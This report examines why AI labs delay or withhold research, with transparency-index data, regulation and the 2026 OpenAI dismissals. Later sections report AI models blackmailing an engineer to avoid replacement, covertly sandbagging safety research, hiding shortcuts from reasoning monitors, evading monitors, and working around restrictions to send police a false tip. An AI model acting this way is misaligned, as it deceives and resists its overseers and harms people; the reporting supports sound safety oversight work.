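A members' forum lets labs share safety work that would help attackers if it were published. A lab that finds a new way around its safeguards can warn its competitors without telling the public. It still benefits if the warning helps a rival avoid an accident, and attackers learn less than they would from a paper. But academics, small developers and most Chinese labs are not members, so they do not see the result unless the Forum publishes it, and outsiders cannot check the work as Bostrom had hoped.

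Private sharing is also hard to arrange. Delaney and colleagues note that cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust concerns, and that researchers may hesitate to discuss anything close to a trade secret. Training methods such as RLHF are the hardest to share privately, because the Forum's founding members sell competing models and each would receive the others' product improvements along with their safety work.

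## 2025–2026: safety findings and methods published, delayed and withheld

By 2025 the leading labs had far more revenue to protect than OpenAI had when it published the InstructGPT paper, and their employees described tighter limits on what they could publish. Companies also disclosed less about how they built their main models. Yet in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published an embarrassing finding about its own models.

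Cheaper replication gives labs a reason to hide information only if it would help a rival catch up, so it explains secrecy about training methods better than secrecy about a model's failings.

### Google DeepMind's rules on papers

Google researchers published the transformer paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that architecture. In 2025 a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

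The remark appeared in an April 2025 article by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris, who cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They reported that DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing.

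DeepMind blocked papers that revealed sensitive details of its Gemini models or compared Gemini unfavourably with competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. It also blocked some work on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid looking hostile. That work covered OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind said that the company did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected developer time to respond.

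DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed and said it still shared a lot of research. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and gave the teams working on Gemini better access to resources. Some scientists left over the rules, and one called a ban on publishing a "career killer" for a researcher.

The reported cases have different explanations. Cheap replication is a plausible reason to delay a paper on how to train a better model, because competitors could use the method. An unfavourable comparison of Gemini with OpenAI's model would teach competitors almost nothing about building a better model, so DeepMind was probably protecting Gemini's reputation.

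The six-month delay makes sense under the disclosure rule. Suppose publishing a new method immediately would cut DeepMind's lead from six months to two. If each month of lead is worth $50 million, publishing would cost DeepMind $200 million. After six months, rivals would have caught up without the paper, so publishing it would cost nothing.

By the same arithmetic, the shorter the imitation lag, the shorter the delay should be. Open models came closest to the frontier in January 2025, shortly before the newspaper's report, so the lag alone does not explain the stricter rules. A better explanation is that each month's lead had become more valuable. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, investors were pressing Google to regain the leadership it had lost to OpenAI.

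Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists use it widely. DeepMind was already more guarded with AlphaFold 3, which it published in May 2024. It withheld the code for six months and then released it for non-commercial use only.

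A separate dispute over contracts became public in November 2026. DeepMind staff in London told the Washington Post that a ban on criticising the company prevented them from sharing things they knew about AI that the public should hear. Most had signed it when they were hired, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among them. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want the older contracts changed too.

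It is unclear whether Google could enforce the ban on criticism. Ordinary confidentiality terms already protect trade secrets, so the ban adds protection only for the company's reputation and can hardly be meant to slow imitation.

### A falling transparency score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the broadest measure of what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data, the results of its risk tests and the number of people who use its products.

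The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report answering the questions. The team compiled reports for another six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the exercise.

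The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The table shows the large developers that appeared in both of the last two editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | (not scored) | 55 | 18 |

These figures exaggerate the fall because the 2025 test was harder. Only nine of the 100 questions carried over unchanged, while 36 were reworked and 55 were new. For instance, companies had previously earned a point for any clear description of what their model could do, but in 2025 they had to list the abilities they had specifically trained for. A high score was still possible, as IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history.

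Some companies did disclose less. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. There is therefore better evidence that disclosure fell than of how much it fell.

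Wan and colleagues group the questions by stage of a model's life, and the averages differ widely.

| Stage | Questions | Average score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model (data, computing power, methods) | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model itself (abilities, risks, release) | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use (policies, monitoring, impact) | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

Companies were most secretive about the information most useful to rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models. This fits the replication argument. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat computing power as a competitive advantage, and they point to copyright lawsuits over training data as another possible reason for secrecy. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit.

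IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, earned every point for disclosing computing power. Neither has a frontier model, so a month's lead is worth little to them, and business customers want to know what went into a model before taking on its risks. IBM also published a rare cost breakdown for a Granite model with 8 billion weights. It spent about $10 million: $4 million on data, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run and $2 million on later training. The final pre-training run was only a fifth of the total, which supports the earlier warning that the price of one run understates the cost of a model.

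Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their model's abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Replication cost does not explain why companies disclosed so little about risk. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear lawsuits from people harmed by a risk the company had documented.

Releasing weights did not make a company transparent. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all released the weights of their main models, and their transparency scores averaged about 30. DeepSeek explained R1's training in detail, but its score was low because it earned few points for disclosing how people use its models and how it handles misuse.

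*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a July 2026 preprint on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, found that AI startups worth more than $1 billion contribute very little to the scientific literature. The study is good evidence that these companies contribute little to scientific journals, but weaker evidence that they disclose little, because it does not count company blogs and technical reports, where OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their safety work.

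### Are labs hoarding safety research?

Safety hoarding means keeping safety findings private for competitive advantage. A lab might do this because business customers pay for reliability. If one company finds a way to stop its AI agents from deleting files or leaking data, it has an advantage to advertise until competitors copy the technique. A lab might also delay an announcement until the public cares more about safety and would praise it more. Meanwhile, other labs build stronger models without the technique, and researchers elsewhere repeat the work.

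Most of the evidence comes from employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published much of its safety work. A former policy researcher there said that publishing required a growing number of approvals and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. But a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI until the company disbanded it in 2024, remembered being mostly free to publish. Anthropic researchers described a policy of publishing safety work even when it hurt the company commercially, though they left some findings unpublished.

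These accounts establish that labs keep some safety research to themselves, but not that they do so to beat competitors. There are at least three more innocent explanations:

- **Time.** Writing a paper takes weeks, and many internal results are too small to justify it.
- **Danger.** A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards helps people who want to do that.
- **Contamination.** If a lab posts its test questions online, they can end up in the training text of later models, which then do well on the test without being safer.

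Each explanation for withholding work implies different behaviour. A lab worried about danger would still warn other labs privately, and a lab worried about contamination would publish its results and withhold only the test questions. A lab hoarding a technique would advertise its benefits to customers but refuse to explain it to anyone. Outsiders rarely know enough about unpublished work to tell which explanation applies.

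There is a precedent in the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road, so safety determines whether those companies have a product at all, while language models face no comparable barrier.

Labs also gain more from withholding some kinds of safety work than others. A company buying an AI agent cares whether the agent will leak its files, but has much less reason to care whether its supplier slightly raises the chance of a global catastrophe, because everyone shares that risk. A lab therefore gains little by withholding work on catastrophic risks, except where the same problem also affects customers. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own tasks is a bad product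 as well as a warning sign of catastrophic risk.

The table sorts the main kinds of withheld work by whether they would help a competitor.

| What labs delay or withhold | Help to a rival | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| New training methods | Large | Replication and revenue |
| Training data | Some | Copyright lawsuits and replication |
| Reasoning traces | Large | Replication |
| Unfavourable comparisons with rivals | Almost none | Reputation |
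| Results of risk tests | Almost none | Legal liability and reputation |
| Techniques that make products more reliable | Some | Revenue, which is true safety hoarding |
| Minor safety results | Little | Time |

A lab can also publish a safety claim without the material needed to check it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the AI Security Institute tested the model independently. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report, and its evidence relied heavily on internal methods.

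One proposal would have NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sort safety claims into three tiers. Authors would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If publication were dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel. If that were impossible too, they could describe the work but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Labs would have less excuse to withhold material by citing danger or contamination, but the rules would bind only labs that want to publish at the conference.

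### Findings that embarrassed their publishers

Labs have a strong incentive to hide evidence of their own models' misbehaviour, but in May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened an engineer. The model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, where emails showed that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

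Many news reports presented this as a defect unique to Claude. The next month Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96 percent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent. Anthropic had received bad publicity for a problem its competitors shared, a harm from disclosure that the imitation lag does not affect.

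All three leading American labs nevertheless published unflattering findings in the autumn of 2026. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities work. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the task was described as safety research and about 16 percent otherwise.

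The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to Astra's ethical doubts about some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and said that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally penalised a model during training for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The penalty taught the model to conceal some of its shortcuts. It openly discussed 61 percent fewer of them, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

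Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Mostly, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

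None of these findings would help a rival build a more capable model, so publishing them gave away almost no lead. They could make rivals safer, because a lab that reads Google's report can check whether its own training penalises written reasoning, and one that reads OpenAI's can run the same comparison on its own models. In the disclosure rule, this is the gain *q* × *h* from preventing someone else's accident.

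The labs may also have had other motives for publishing. The Philadelphia police had received Claude's tip and could have revealed it themselves. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Google included its finding in a safety report for a new model, and California now requires large developers to publish safety information at launch. OpenAI's report is the clearest voluntary disclosure of the three, because it concerned internal research that customers would probably never have seen. But we cannot tell from three published findings what fraction of such findings the labs publish.

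### Hidden reasoning and outside researchers

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces in 2024 partly to stop competitors training on them, which also kept the traces from outside safety researchers. A trace is often the best evidence of why a model did something. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and reports success, its trace may reveal whether it planned to hide the failure or misread the test. Someone who sees only the final answer, or a summary written for customers, may not be able to tell.

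Labs rely on models' reasoning traces for their own safety checks, typically by having a second AI model read each trace and flag signs of deception or sabotage. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 colleagues at several labs and institutes called this monitoring a fragile opportunity, because later training methods could make the traces less informative. They asked developers to measure how well monitoring works and to publish the results.

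OpenAI reported such a problem with GPT-6 Astra. It found that models of this class could evade its monitors when researchers told them to try, although it saw no evidence that they hid reasoning inside ordinary text. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Korbak, by then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline, according to the AI publication Transformer. He said that monitoring written reasoning had no good substitute.

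Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Astra before its release. In its traces, Astra noted much more often than its predecessor had that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that this limited what the tests could show. Transformer points out that Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than the traces suggest. Both observations required special access.

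Outsiders can instead study the reasoning traces of open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. This helps them develop methods, but those models are older and may behave differently. For example, nobody could have learned from gpt-oss that Astra relies less on written reasoning.

A lab could publish a sample of reasoning traces, but a sample large enough to study is also large enough to train an imitator. The s1 team trained its model on only 1,000 examples. Giving vetted researchers access under contract would avoid most of that risk. The risk of imitation therefore explains why labs hide traces from the public, but not why they would refuse to share them with trusted evaluators.

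Google's accident supports the other reason OpenAI gave in 2024 for hiding reasoning traces, that training them to look presentable makes them less useful for monitoring. This is a weaker reason for hiding them, since OpenAI later published gpt-oss's traces without such training.

### Sharing with competitors

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests.

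Neither company had to reveal its weights or methods, because the tests needed only the models' answers. But rivals can also use a model's answers to distill it. That month, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing services. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

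Both companies also released safety tools for anyone to use. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a program in which one AI model tests another in invented situations and a third scores the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 situations. The same month OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that judge whether text breaks a policy written by the developer using them. Such tools fit the disclosure rule, under which a lab gains when rivals use its safety work.

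Antitrust law can make private cooperation between labs harder. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines how American antitrust law might apply. The law restricts competitors from agreeing to limit output, fix prices or divide up markets. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold could look like a limit on output, and exchanging details of unreleased models could look like sharing commercially sensitive plans.

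The uncertainty grew at the end of 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic had asked the government that year to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may discourage labs from cooperating even if their fears are unfounded, and suggests legal protections modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it published few details of how this works.

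Antitrust law may explain why labs have not agreed to pause together, but not why a lab would withhold a safety paper. Publishing a paper is much less likely to look like collusion than sharing it privately with a competitor.

### What the law requires

From 2025 governments began to require some of the openness that had previously been voluntary for labs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

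SB 53 pushes AI developers to be more open about risk. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish, though they must explain the removal as far as they can, and they do not have to describe their training methods. They can therefore still withhold the information most useful to rivals.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with penalties possible from August 2026. Most developers can comply by signing a code of practice. According to Wan and colleagues, the Act requires little public disclosure beyond a summary of training data, and the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing more. Seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the code in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

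Signatories of the code scored 11 points higher on average than other companies, but the code appeared too late to have caused this. It does seem to have affected what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the code, to its own safety framework. The data summary may have a larger effect, because companies disclose least about their training data.

Falling replication costs could weaken laws that identify frontier models by their training computation. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in California's law. If the computation needed to match a model falls tenfold each year, a rival could match Grok 4 with 10²⁶ operations after about eight months, and with less after that. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is already below the threshold. The law requires a state department to review its definitions every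 year, which could fix the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal avoids the problem by also covering any paper that tests a model for dangerous abilities, however little computation the model took.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring written reasoning. OpenAI accused all three of a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

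The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluation group. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Korbak had publicly criticised the decline in monitoring, but that does not show that the criticism led to his dismissal. OpenAI could have a legitimate reason to restrict what its researchers share, even with a safety evaluator, because details of unreleased models or security systems could cause harm if they spread.

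Protection from imitators is a weak explanation here, because METR does not sell models that compete with OpenAI's. Information given to METR would help a rival only if it was then passed on or leaked. California's law offers limited help in such a case. It protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but does not list outside evaluators among those it protects.

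Less than four weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI published its finding that Astra underperformed on safety research. The company was still willing to reveal an embarrassing result when it controlled the timing and wording. The dispute with the three researchers was about whether employees may decide for themselves what an outside evaluator needs to know.
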